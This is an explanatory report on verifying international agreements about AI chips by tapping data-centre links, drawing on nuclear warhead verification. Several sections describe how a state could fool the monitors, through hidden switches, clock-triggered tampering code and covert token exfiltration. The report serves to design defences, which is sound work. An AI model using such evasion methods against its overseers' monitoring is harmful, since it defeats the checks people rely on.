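# Verifying the Communication Links of AI Hardware by Mutual Inspection

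## What AI chips exchange data with, and what the traffic shows

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs the majority of them. A leading AI model is too large for one chip, so companies install thousands of chips in data centres and connect them with several kinds of network. Researchers have proposed that rival states could monitor these networks to check compliance with an agreement limiting the uses of AI chips. No treaty provides for this yet. The proposal relies on the fact that chips working on a large model have to exchange data constantly, and what they exchange depends on the job.

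The two jobs that matter here are training and inference. In training, the chips produce a model by working through a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's weights after each batch. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. In inference, the chips use a finished model to answer a request, computing the reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

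### Outward from one chip

The shortest link is between the processor and its own memory, which sits in the same package. The memory holds the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives a memory rate of about 8 terabytes per second for each chip in NVIDIA's GB300, a rack-sized machine. No cable carries this traffic, so a monitor on the cables misses it.

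Each chip also exchanges data with its neighbours. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, four to a tray, and NVLink, a proprietary NVIDIA connection, joins each GPU to the rest at 1.8 terabytes per second. In racks of this type, the connections run through cable cartridges at the rear, as NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes. The cables are copper, which costs less than optical fibre over a few metres. When engineers spread one model over several chips, the chips must pass activations back and forth for every token, and NVLink carries most of that traffic. Data rates keep rising. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) puts NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip at 19.2 terabytes per second for memory and 3.0 for NVLink, both below the figures NVIDIA first announced.

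Links between racks use optical fibre instead of copper. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, part of a reference design for cloud companies, gives each GPU its own link to a compute network that joins the racks, at 400 gigabits per second in the GB200 generation and 800 in the GB300. (Network engineers measure in bits and memory engineers in bytes; a byte is eight bits.) During training, this network carries gradients, the corrections the chips calculate for the model's weights. Racks are grouped into pods, each of which works as one unit. NVIDIA's design allows up to 1,152 GPUs in a pod, and other common designs have 256.

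A storage network connects the servers to the disks. The servers use it to read training data and the weights of any model that the chips are about to run, and to write checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model part-way through its training. The traffic comes in bursts. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an engineering study last updated in April 2026, cites the file system of the Chinese company DeepSeek, where traffic peaked near 40 gigabytes per second and averaged about 3.

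An ordinary Ethernet network, which engineers call the in-band network, carries users' requests, the replies, and the commands that start and schedule jobs. It can share cables with other networks. In the Rubin cluster described in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, it shares physical switches with the storage network, and only software keeps the two apart.

Administrators use another network to configure machines and recover them when the main networks fail. It connects to the management port of every server, switch, storage device and power shelf, and has its own uplink to the outside. At 1 gigabit per second for each tray, it is easily the slowest network in the building, but a one-terabyte model would still cross such a link in a little over two hours.

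All data entering or leaving the site by cable crosses the data-centre edge, which is usually a small number of fibres with firewalls behind them. Engineers call this boundary traffic north-south, and they call internal traffic between machines east-west.

Serving users takes up very little of this capacity. Cankaya estimated the traffic from a pod of 32 servers and 256 GPUs, using speeds that DeepSeek had published for its own service. Six servers process prompts and 26 generate replies, at a combined 385,000 tokens per second. Each token is sent in a wrapper of about 250 bytes that holds the model's name, the time and other labels, so the pod sends 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits. The prompts add less than 2 megabytes per second. Newer hardware is faster, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, take 10,000 tokens per second per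 chip as a rough upper figure for DeepSeek's R1 model. At that speed the same pod would send about 5 gigabits per second, while a single chip's link to the compute network can carry 400 or 800 gigabits per second.

These figures are calculations that count only conversations with users. Logs, backups, software updates and fresh data also cross the edge, and Cankaya had no figures for that mixture from a working AI data centre. The estimate for a site of 200,000 chips is about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, the study's cost estimate assumes monitoring equipment that can handle a hundred times as much traffic.

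The table gives the figures for the links in the same unit. The figures for storage, user traffic and the edge describe actual or estimated use, and the rest are capacities.

| Link | What it carries | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | Weights, activations | About 64,000 per chip (GB300) |
| Chip to chip within a rack | Activations | 14,400 per chip (GB300) |
| Compute network between racks | Gradients, some activations | 400 to 800 per chip |
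| Storage network | Datasets, models, checkpoints | 24 on average, 320 at peak (DeepSeek's system) |
| In-band Ethernet | Prompts, replies, job commands | 1 to 5 per 256-chip pod, for user traffic |
| Management network | Administrators' commands | 1 per tray |
| Data-centre edge | All boundary traffic | About 600 per 200,000 chips, for user traffic |

### Why training and inference look different

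Large-scale training runs many copies of the same model in parallel. Each copy processes a different batch of data and computes a gradient, which contains one number for each weight showing how that weight should change. The copies combine their gradients before the next step begins, repeating this exchange every few seconds for weeks or months. Inference does not require this exchange because each copy answers its own users' requests independently.

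Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, a full set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. If a copy of the model sends one set and receives another in every ten-second step, it moves roughly 270 gigabytes per second. A 72-chip rack that answers users moves about 1.4 megabytes per second, at two bytes per token. They round the difference to a factor of 100,000. Counting the 250-byte wrapper as well as the bare token reduces the factor to about 1,500, which is still easy to detect.

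Their measurements show the same pattern on a far smaller scale. On two servers with two older NVIDIA chips each, training small language models continuously moved 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text requests moved about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to training, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model before the first request also produced a brief spike, in one direction only.

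The inference figure probably makes the method look more effective than it is, since the text model fitted inside one server. DeepSeek spreads one copy of its model over 18 servers to generate replies, and those servers exchange activations continuously. The contrast between training and inference traffic therefore holds only on links between groups of chips that each contain a complete model. Within such a group, both produce heavy traffic, so its volume will not distinguish them, though its contents might.

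Some kinds of training also resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and updating the weights is a small part of the work. Other methods update only a fraction of the weights, which shrinks the gradients. Developers can also let the copies train separately for long stretches. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had two copies exchange results once every 500 steps, total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, although each exchange still stood out as a spike. Heavy, steady traffic between pods is therefore good evidence of conventional training, but its absence is weaker evidence that no training is happening. For the same reason, keeping data rates under a cap doesn't rule out training.

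Storage traffic can also help distinguish training from serving users. A server that answers users reads its model's weights once and keeps them in memory. A training run reads new data throughout and saves checkpoints, each of which is a new model.

### Claims a state might want checked

In the literature, the prover is the party that owns the chips and must show it is keeping the agreement, and the verifier is the party that checks its claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a treaty may put each state in both roles, so that each demonstrates its own compliance while it examines the other's.

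An obvious claim to check is that no undeclared training is going on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers one version of this claim, in which a state promises that its known chips are not being used for a training run above an agreed size. The volume of traffic helps inspectors check this promise, for the reasons above, and so do the checkpoints on the storage network.

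An agreement might also allow only approved models. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the example of a rule that a model must pass standard tests before anyone uses it, even inside the company that made it. Traffic volume can't show whether a model is an approved one, because two models of similar size produce much the same amount of traffic. The verifier needs to know which weights crossed the storage network. It could also ask for a replay, which means running the approved model again on a recorded request and checking whether it produces the recorded reply.

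A prover might run an approved model at a declared site but secretly serve an outside user that the agreement excludes, such as a customer or a branch of its own government. Cankaya considers the covert use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect. The weights are the approved ones, and the traffic looks normal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise notes that devices recording only communication patterns and energy use cannot show what the chips are computing. The verifier can still check boundary traffic, where every reply that leaves should answer a request the prover has declared.

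### Commitments and random checks

Someone has to examine the contents of the traffic to establish which model ran, or for whom. The prover wants to protect these contents most, because they include customers' messages and sometimes the model's weights. The usual solution is a commitment, a short fingerprint that commits the prover to specific data without revealing them.

A device on the link puts the passing data through a hash function, a public formula that turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. The same data always give the same string, and any alteration gives a different one. With a good hash function, there is no practical way to find other data that give the same string. The verifier keeps the strings while the prover keeps the data, and months later the verifier can pick a string and demand the data that produced it. If the prover has lost or altered the data,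 the check will fail. In most designs, the data then go to an isolated set of computers that examines them and releases only a verdict, so the verifier never reads them.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of laboratory notes from the engineering firm Amodo Design, lists two things for the verifier to establish: that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did (completeness), and that the declarations are true (correctness). A hash only fixes the record of what crossed the link, so the verifier still has to use that record to check both.

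Checking everything would take about as many chips as the original work, so the verifier draws records at random after the prover has committed to them. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records involve a violation and the verifier checks *n* records. The probability of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because each check misses with probability 1 − p, and the violation goes unnoticed only if all *n* checks miss. Three hundred checks find a 1% violation rate with about 95% probability. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so the same 300 checks serve for a million records or a billion. Rarer violations cost more: Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks find a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% probability.

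The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation it examines. If it fails to do so half the time, the 95% in the example falls to about 78%. The formula also suits ongoing violations, such as a long training run or a steady stream of hidden customers. If a single record among a million is forbidden, 300 checks have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

### Declared sites only

Random checks can draw only on existing records, and a monitor at one data centre records nothing about undeclared chips at another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the problem of hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips from that of accounting for known ones. Network taps, which copy traffic from a link, help with the known sites. For the hidden ones, Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence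 agencies, with satellite images as a supplement.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at known sites, cameras would show that none leave, and factory monitoring would detect new ones. This is conceivable because the supply chain is narrow. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The first count is the weak point, because chips that a state acquired earlier may already be at sites unknown to the inspectors.

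## Why both sides must be able to check the checking equipment

At a declared site, everything the verifier learns about the traffic comes from the tap and the device that hashes the copied data. Someone has to build this equipment, install it in the data centre and maintain it for years. The prover fears that it will leak secrets, and the verifier fears that it will produce a false record. Cankaya plans for the worst case, where each party is a government working with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world.

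### Who supplies the tap

If the verifier supplies the tap, a foreign device sits next to the prover's model weights and customers' messages. The tap should send out only hashes, but hashes and encrypted files both look like random data, so a dishonest tap could send encrypted pieces of a stolen model instead. How much it could steal depends on how often it reports. If a pod sends its users 96 megabytes per second and the tap reports a 32-byte hash for every 1,500-byte packet, the hashes add up to about 2 megabytes per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under six days. With one hash per megabyte of traffic, the same theft would take about ten years. According to Cankaya, data could also leave the building through a signal that doesn't use the fibre, or through an inspector or guard who secretly works for the verifier.

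If the prover supplies the tap, the danger of a leak mostly disappears, but the verifier has little reason to trust the record. The tap could skip the traffic of a secret customer, or hash harmless data prepared in advance. Random checks of the record can't catch this, and testing the tap beforehand may not either. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a joint paper from a Russian and an American weapons laboratory, describes the problem of the hidden switch, in which a system could give accurate results during calibration and false ones in actual use.

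A neutral country or a commercial supplier could provide the tap instead. Both parties would then have to trust the supplier's staff, its software and the factory that made its chips, any of which the other party might have compromised. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that what matters is who last had sole control of the equipment. Inspectors should therefore treat even an off-the-shelf device as the inspected side's own if that side bought it and had it ready when they arrived.

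This rule also causes trouble for equipment that the verifier brings. No government will let a foreign device into a sensitive building without examining it, and examining it gives the government a chance to alter it. Hosts had that chance under New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. According to Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment in the inspectors' presence, and kept it in a host-controlled building between inspections. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state with such access could defeat most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed.

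So each arrangement that reassures one party gives the other a reason to refuse. The alternative is joint inspection, where both parties examine the same device and neither is then left alone with it. It differs from reciprocal inspection, where each party inspects the other's sites. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's missiles under several treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest of these arrangements, though the inspections mostly involved simple measurements. Reciprocity gives each side a reason to moderate its demands, since it must accept at home whatever it demands abroad, but it doesn't show that any particular device works as claimed. American inspectors at a Chinese data centre would still not know whether their hosts had altered the device, even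 if Chinese inspectors had the same worry in the United States.

### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear arms control has faced this problem since the 1980s. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors need to know that the warheads presented to them are real, because the state could dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. Warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a radiation detector can identify both. But a full measurement would also reveal how much material the weapon contains and how it is arranged, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

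The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. In what arms-control engineers call certification, the host satisfies itself that the device is safe to use and will reveal nothing beyond the agreed result. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the result is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the device. (In ordinary computer security, authentication means checking a user's identity.) In an AI agreement, the host corresponds to the prover and the inspector to the verifier. Brotz reduces both processes to testing that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. Showing that it does nothing else is much harder, because it means proving that something is absent.

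One of the earliest barriers was CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Sastre (1988), in *CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology)*, proposed it as a way for two states to use confidential information without disclosing it. CIVET follows the attribute method, checking a list of negotiated properties, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. It has a high-resolution germanium detector, an Intel 186 processor and custom software with no general-purpose operating system. Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier (1999), in *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, report that American agencies used it on warheads and warhead components in exercises. Vanier and Sviridov describe a later collaboration that came closer to joint inspection than any other work on CIVET, in which experts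 at the Russian institute VNIIA independently evaluated its hardware design and code.

Sandia National Laboratories built the best-known alternative, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It uses the template method, which compares each object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors could obtain that warhead by choosing one at random from a deployed missile. The comparison needs only a simple sodium-iodide detector, and a measurement takes minutes instead of hours, but the recording is secret and must be stored safely. TRIS divides the work between two computers in a tamper-proof case. The "red" computer handles the secret data and passes only a harmless result to the "black" one, which communicates with the people in the room.

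*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews these and later systems. Most of the designers called simplicity important, but most of their systems were complicated. The last two devices in the table are Kütt and Glaser's own.

| Barrier | Method | Processor and software |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Attribute | Intel 186 and a programmable chip; custom software |
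| AMS/IB, for talks between Russia, the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Attribute | Five computers; DOS and Windows |
| NG-AMS, its successor | Attribute | A computer running Windows XP, with an 8-bit chip as the barrier |
| TRIS | Template | 586-class processor; DOS and custom software |
| UK–Norway Initiative | Attribute | 8-bit chip at 16 MHz; open-source custom software |
| IBX | Template | 866 MHz processor and a programmable chip; Linux |
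| IBX II | Template | 8-bit chip from the 1970s at 1 MHz; custom software |

### Why no barrier won acceptance

These devices could measure radiation well enough, but Kütt and Glaser write that none of them satisfied both parties at once. The host had to allow measurements on secret objects, and the inspector had to be highly confident in the outcome, which might mean examining the device afterwards. But a device that has just measured a warhead may still hold secrets, so the host won't let anyone open it.

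Most projects ended up assuming that the host would supply the barrier. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) point out that this makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult. The inspectors would have to examine the host's device in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools.

Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. Electronic devices give off faint radio signals that may reveal what they are processing, and engineers can hide these signals by broadcasting noise. Kryukov and colleagues ruled this out because an extra transmitter inside the barrier would look suspicious. They used shielding instead. They also chose circuit boards with only two layers, so that every connection is visible. If anyone opened the case during a measurement, the device would wipe its memory. It would also display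 each result after a fixed delay, because the processing time could reveal something about the material.

Kryukov and colleagues thought that experts with complete documentation could find any hidden switch in the software by reading it instruction by instruction. They were not confident of finding one in the hardware, because no document available to them showed how the silicon inside a chip was arranged. Buying parts from several makers on the open market would help, but could not rule one out. *Trusted Processor* therefore assumes that hidden switches may exist and tries to block any signal that could activate them.

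Nearly twenty years later, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) states that complete physical inspection is still not possible for digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. A saboteur at the factory can alter a chip without changing its visible layout. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) states that the inspector could use a hidden function to obtain secrets, and the host could use one to make a fake warhead pass inspection.

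Cankaya sums up the problem with a quotation, which the working paper credits to "one review", that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The quotation appears to come from Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, to which Cankaya links. This is a research paper rather than a review of electronic security, and it proposes a new technique that protects the secret measurement without relying on electronics or software. The quotation is ten years old, but Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024. A proof may still be possible in principle. Engineers can prove some properties of a design mathematically, but they have no method, accepted by both sides, of showing that the finished machine matches the design and contains nothing more.

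#### Testing a device that the other side has held

Inspectors who can't look inside a chip can still test how the device behaves, but a test can miss malicious code that activates only during the real inspection. Vavrek and colleagues built a small radiation detector and attacked it with code that checked the clock and, during the expected inspection, counted a random 10% of the gamma rays twice. A host could then remove 10% of the radioactive material from a warhead and still pass. The code replaced functions in a common software library and left the inspectors' own program unchanged, so checking that program's hash would not have revealed the attack.

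Their defence is to run the device through a secret, random sequence of settings before handing it over, and to repeat the same sequence when it comes back. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of readings never match exactly. For each setting, the inspectors compare the counts *p* from the first run with the counts *p′* from the second, over the detector's 1,024 energy channels:

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

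Chance alone would produce a result near 1, and a much larger result suggests tampering. The method detected both attacks it was tested against.

A network tap would be easier to test in one way, because hashing involves no chance and any difference is a sign of trouble. But a particular 16-byte pattern in the traffic could trigger a hidden switch in the tap, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such patterns, so random testing would practically never find the right one. The inspectors also need to run their second test before the host can undo its tampering. This is harder with a tap because it stays in the prover's building, working continuously, whereas a detector goes back to the inspectors after the inspection. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

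#### Simple enough to trust

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid the problem by using much older hardware. Their IBX II runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built replicas from individual transistors. It's also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s hid a function in it to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed. The device records 262,144 gamma rays in two or three minutes, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the totals with a template. It clearly distinguished a reference source from a slightly different one in tests that measured each source 150 times.

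A device like the IBX II could not monitor a data centre. The IBX II can take in at most about 20,000 one-byte readings per second, and the user traffic of a single pod is nearly 5,000 times greater. Cankaya concludes that researchers in the nuclear work failed to build a jointly trusted system for anything more complex than extremely minimal single-purpose chips. A tap on a fast fibre is much more complex than that, because it needs a sophisticated processor just to turn the light into bits.

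The thirty years of failure are a little less discouraging than they sound, because no treaty called for measurements on the warheads themselves. New START allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Governments therefore never had to choose between an imperfect barrier and no agreement. But the record still gives a good idea of how long a jointly trusted processor might take, and AI hardware changes much faster than warheads do.

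Some nuclear researchers have stopped trying to build a trustworthy computer and instead design inspections in which no computer handles the secret. In one scheme that Philippe and colleagues describe, the host prepares X-ray films carrying a negative image of the warhead and seals them in envelopes. The inspector decides at random which film goes behind which object. When the X-rays pass through a genuine warhead, its image cancels the negative and the film comes out evenly grey, which reveals nothing. To pass off a fake, the host must prepare a film to match it and hope that the inspector puts that film behind the fake. With 26 films, the chance of that is 1 in 26, so the host gets caught about 96% of the time.

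### Deterring a cheater who fears detection

The equipment does not have to be perfect if the other side is afraid of being found out. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, whose *Security Against Covert Adversaries* describes an attacker who will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. A state in an arms agreement is often in this position. It wants the benefits of the agreement as well as the benefits of cheating, and it loses the former if the other side finds out. In Cankaya's summary, cheating does not pay when

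q × C > G

where *q* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain. If exposure would cost a state twenty times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5% should be enough to deter it.

A covert adversary has to succeed every time, whereas an attacker in computer security can usually fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a violation carries a 5% risk of discovery each day, the risk over 50 days is about 92%. Several weak defences can also add up to a strong one. Five layers that each have a 40% chance of detecting an attack will together detect it about 92% of the time, provided that they work independently. A prover that attacks the verifier's monitor can't switch it off, because the missing hashes would reveal the attack, so it has to make the monitor produce a convincing false record.

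Cankaya acknowledges a weakness in the calculation. A state can build a copy of the whole installation and practise on it in secret, where failure has no consequences, and then use only an attack that has proved reliable. Joint inspection may make this easier, since a party that has examined every component knows exactly what to copy. Cankaya replies that the attack must still get through every layer at the same time, on every attempt. This makes the attacker's task harder, but the 92% in the example depends on the layers failing independently, and an attacker who has rehearsed against all of them together has removed much of the uncertainty about whether the attack will work.

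The most useful defences are therefore the ones an attacker can't copy. A state can't rehearse against the verifier's future random choices, or against a secret test sequence like the one Vavrek and colleagues propose. Cankaya also wants the verifier to be able to re-examine old traffic with new methods, so a cheater would have to fool software that hasn't been written yet.

Deterrence probably also works better against a cheating prover than against a spying verifier. A banned training run lasts weeks or months, so monitors have many chances to notice it. Stealing a model may take much less time, and discovering the theft afterwards does not bring the weights back. A state might decide that a leading model is worth the scandal, particularly if it was already planning to leave the agreement. Punishment is also uncertain, because a faulty component can cause a failed hash check just as an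 attack can, and an accused state can always blame the component. It is therefore safer to protect the prover's secrets by making leaks physically difficult than by relying on punishment.

### One shared device, or one from each side

Designers can try to make a single device that both parties trust. Brotz proposes that the parties follow its whole development together, starting with an agreed list of functions. They would check the circuit diagram against that list, then the list of connections against the diagram, the board layout against the connections, and the finished board against the layout. Where a trusted version already exists, the comparison can be exact, and a single wrong bit means failure. Where none exists, experts have to work out what the new version does and whether it does anything extra. Some doubt will usually remain after that, and many of the necessary tools are still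 research projects or do not exist.

The parties can also divide one device between them. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to TRIS in which the host supplies the hardware for the red side and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side to receive the result. The host therefore controls the parts that could transmit a secret, and the inspector controls the calculation. The inspector must still trust the host's hardware to run the program faithfully, so this design reduces the hidden-switch problem but does not eliminate it.

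Cankaya would abandon the shared processor, and recommends that researchers put very little effort into building one. Instead, each party would use a processor it made itself, which the other party need not trust. Optical splitters would give both processors the same data, and each party would check the other's results. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. The parties would then need to jointly inspect only the parts without digital logic, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and the enclosures around them, which are far easier to examine than a chip.

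This seems the more promising direction for monitoring data centres, because it does not depend on solving a problem that the nuclear researchers failed to solve. But even a processor that only one government trusts can take years and expensive facilities to produce, and a state without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally. The arrangement is also still a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated how the parts behave together, and in the blog post Cankaya invites others to build a physical version.

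## Choosing which links to monitor and finding every path

A tap records only the link it sits on, so even a trustworthy tap misses data sent over another cable. The parties must therefore first draw a monitored perimeter, a physical boundary around a group of chips that data should cross only on monitored links. They then list every cable that crosses the boundary and decide what to do with each one. The boundary can enclose a whole site, a pod, a rack or a single chip. With a smaller boundary, the verifier can see more of what the chips are doing, but has to deal with more cables and faster ones.

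### Where to draw the boundary

The data-centre edge is the easiest place to start. To run a secret job, a prover has to get instructions to the chips, run the job without leaving a trace, and get the results out. If the site has no other connection to the outside world, the instructions and results have to pass through the few fibres at the edge. Cankaya argues that perfect monitoring there would, in theory, make every other tap unnecessary.

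Perfect monitoring is hard to achieve because a service run in secret needs very little link capacity. In one of Cankaya's examples, 100,000 chips produce 100 million tokens per second and the prover wants to smuggle out 0.1% of them. Without their wrappers, those tokens need only 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second. Ordinary user traffic from a site of that size would be about 300 gigabits per second, so the verifier would have to detect roughly one part in 100,000 of the traffic. Cankaya guesses that strict rules on the format of outgoing data could limit hidden messages to about 100 bits per second, but this still needs testing on real traffic.

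Training across several sites complicates monitoring, because gradients then cross the edge. A commenter on Cankaya's overview of the scheme suspected that an agreement would have to forbid such training, since the verifier couldn't be sure that data sent to a second site went no further. Taps at both ends of the connecting fibre would help, provided the second site is also monitored. The volume of data looks manageable. If each site combines its gradients before sending them, and the sites exchange them every ten seconds, training a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 would add about 2 terabits per second.

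A boundary around each pod crosses the links that carry gradients between pods, so a large conventional training run has to send data across it. This data is easy to recognise because gradients and activations travel as tensors (large arrays of numbers), and two different computations will practically never produce the same tensor. The verifier can therefore compare a captured tensor with a replay of the declared job. But a job that fits inside one pod never reaches the taps on this boundary, and pods vary widely in size. Google's can hold more than 9,000 of its own AI chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one.

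Taps between racks would also record the activations of a model spread over several racks. This advantage is shrinking as racks grow. Cankaya thinks that NVL576, a very large rack NVIDIA has planned, could alone train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026.

Taps on a single chip's connections would record nearly everything it receives and sends, but Baker and colleagues consider them very difficult to build. They would have to handle terabytes per second, on a memory connection that has no cable and on NVLink, whose design is proprietary. Tapping every chip would also require millions of taps. Links between servers are easier to tap because they run at around 100 gigabytes per second, their specifications are more open, and technicians can swap the parts. But taps on these links miss so much that Baker and colleagues see them more as a supplement to replay than as an independent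 guarantee.

That sounds much less confident than Cankaya's view of the edge, but the two want taps for different purposes. Baker and colleagues want to learn from the traffic what the chips computed, which requires monitoring close to the chips. Cankaya mainly wants to stop a prover from benefiting from a secret computation, and controlling what enters and leaves may be enough for that.

Encryption can make a link unsuitable for monitoring, wherever the boundary is drawn. If the prover holds the keys, it can hand them over later so the traffic can be checked. But NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting NVLink and storage traffic with keys that even the data centre's owner can't read. A hash of such traffic would be almost useless. Cankaya reports that most leading AI hardware still sends its internal traffic unencrypted.

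| Boundary | What taps there can reveal | What they miss | Parts, as a share of data-centre cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Prompts, replies, commands, imported data | Work inside the site; very small hidden flows | Under 0.01% | Low: few links, and delay matters little |
| Pod | Gradients between pods; models and datasets from storage | Jobs that fit in one pod | About 0.2% for sampled gradients, plus 0.3–0.8% for storage | Moderate: splitters on hundreds of fibres |
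| Rack | Activations passing between racks | Jobs that fit in one rack | Up to about 1.5%, sampled | High: often needs new optical parts |
| Chip | Nearly all data the chip exchanges | Calculations inside the chip | No estimate | Very high: redesigned hardware |

### Why fibre is easier to tap than copper

An optical splitter diverts some of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. It needs no power and doesn't have to decode the data. Network operators already use passive taps of this kind for troubleshooting and security, as the cabling company Siemon explains. The main drawback is that the original link gets less light.

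Engineers measure the loss in decibels. If a splitter leaves a fraction *f* of the light on the original fibre, then

loss = −10 × log₁₀(f)

Losses in decibels add up along a link, and the link fails when the total exceeds what the receiver can tolerate. For one common type of 400-gigabit link, Cankaya gives a limit of 2.7 decibels when the connectors are somewhat reflective. Suppose that such a link has 100 metres of fibre and four connectors, and that the splitter leaves 90% of the light:

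| Source of loss | Decibels |
|---|---|
| Four connectors, at 0.35 each | 1.40 |
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.04 |
| Splitter, including imperfections and two joints | 0.76 |
| Total | 2.20 |
| Margin left | 0.50 |

A splitter that leaves 95% of the light would raise the margin to about 0.74 decibels, and running the cable directly, with two connectors instead of four, would add another 0.7. Splitters for ordinary monitoring can take much more light. The example splitter in CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* leaves only 70%, which would reduce the signal by about 1.85 decibels and break this link.

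Half a decibel is a small margin. Lasers weaken with age, and Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some working links received far less light than most. Across a large site, even a small extra loss will make a few of the weakest links fail, and one faulty link can interrupt a training job on thousands of chips. Taking less light protects the link but makes the copy fainter. At 400 gigabits, a sensitive receiver can probably read a copy made with 10% of the light. For the 1.6-terabit links now coming into use, Cankaya expects the copy to need amplifying.

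All this applies to single-mode fibre, whose narrow core gives light only one path. Multimode fibre has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers, but only over short distances. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that builders generally save money by wiring pods with copper or multimode optics, and use longer-range optics between groups of pods. On multimode links, Cankaya finds that a splitter works only if it takes no more than 5% of the light and the cable runs directly between devices. No suitable amplifier exists for the faint copy the splitter produces. In practice, the owner would have to replace the transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Google's pods are even harder to monitor, because one fibre carries traffic in both directions at the same wavelength.

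Copper has no equivalent of a splitter. At 224 gigabits per second, the signal can lose up to 45 decibels in transit, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its power, and the receiving chip needs a great deal of processing to recover the bits. A branch in the wire would weaken the signal further and cause reflections, so a copper tap has to receive the signal, rebuild it and send it on.

One way to copy the data is with a retimer, a small chip already used to clean up signals on long copper links. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each, and those for faster links will probably add more. These small delays add up because the AI chips exchange activations many times for every token. Standard retimers also have no output for a copy, so their manufacturers would have to add one. The other way is to copy the data inside the switch that connects the AI chips, where it exists as plain bits.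 This adds no delay, but only the switch's designer can make the change. For NVLink that is NVIDIA, and a Chinese inspector might not accept a tap that an American company had built into its own switch. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

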